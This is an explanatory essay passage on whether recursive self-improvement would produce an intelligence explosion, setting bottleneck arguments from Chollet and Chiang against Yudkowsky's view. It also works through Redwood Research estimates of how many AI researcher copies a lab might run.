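In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This fits the evidence from AI research, where faster coding leaves labs waiting for experiments. A bottleneck can slow progress a great deal, but it does not explain why a system would stop at the level of human engineers in particular.

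According to the summary quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he also thinks that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, other people and culture, and that people's surroundings currently limit them more than their brains do. A better brain in the same surroundings might then achieve little more.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang takes a similar position in his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his view that an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more people examine its assumptions. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, reports and largely accepts his claim that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. People build on tools and ideas left by others, without being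 born any cleverer.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same history. People could build on the gains from agriculture, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI systems could both add to the shared stock of knowledge and improve their own equivalent of the brain. He therefore expects them to progress faster than human civilisation has.

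Chiang's claim may also apply less well to AI than it first appears. Redwood Research imagines 20,000 copies at the start of full automation, each working at 50 times human speed, together doing the work of a million researchers. The copies could share code, notes and results, as a civilisation does, and would start with much of human knowledge from their training text.

Chollet and Chiang make a strong case against Good's picture of a lone machine that designs its successor by thinking harder. They also give good reasons to expect obstacles outside the AI, such as slow experiments. But neither gives a reason to expect those obstacles to appear exactly when AI matches a human engineer.

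Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or improve ever faster, with only a narrow range between the two. Events since 2013 have neither confirmed nor refuted this. AI has sped up research, but labs also kept adding people and chips, so nobody can tell what AI would have done without that help.

### More workers of the same quality

If some obstacle did hold AI at the level of human engineers, but the other two parts of the Redwood estimate still applied, a millionfold rise in effective compute would allow about 730 times as many copies, each nearly 4 times as fast. The workforce would then do about 2,800 times as much labour, making the million researchers at the start equivalent to 2.8 billion. The lab could probably run even more copies, because it would not need to use any of the gain to make them smarter.

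By Chalmers's definition, a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent, and an explosion in speed could happen without an explosion in intelligence, or the other way round.

If each doubling of the workforce raises research output by 41% (a λ of 0.5), 2,800 times as much labour would produce only about 53 times as much output. A fixed supply of chips for experiments could reduce that to less than ten times.

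Adding more thinkers can also be a poor substitute for having better ones. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a team of thousands of people who voted on each move. Yudkowsky discusses the match in connection with how poorly problem-solving power scales with the number of people. He expects machines to combine their efforts more efficiently, but copies of one system might all make the same mistake.

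Faster thinking helps with work that can't be split among more copies. If each step in a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians may finish it hardly any sooner than one, but a single mathematician who thinks 200 times as fast would finish a year's work in under two days. Still, Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and notes that humans came to dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons.

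A limit on quality might not be permanent either. If models stalled because they had run out of useful text or reliable scores, a very large workforce with the skill of ordinary engineers could write new problems with checkable answers, collect data from experiments and build better tests of research judgement, as human engineers already do. This extra labour could fix a shortage of data, but not a fundamental limit on intelligence.
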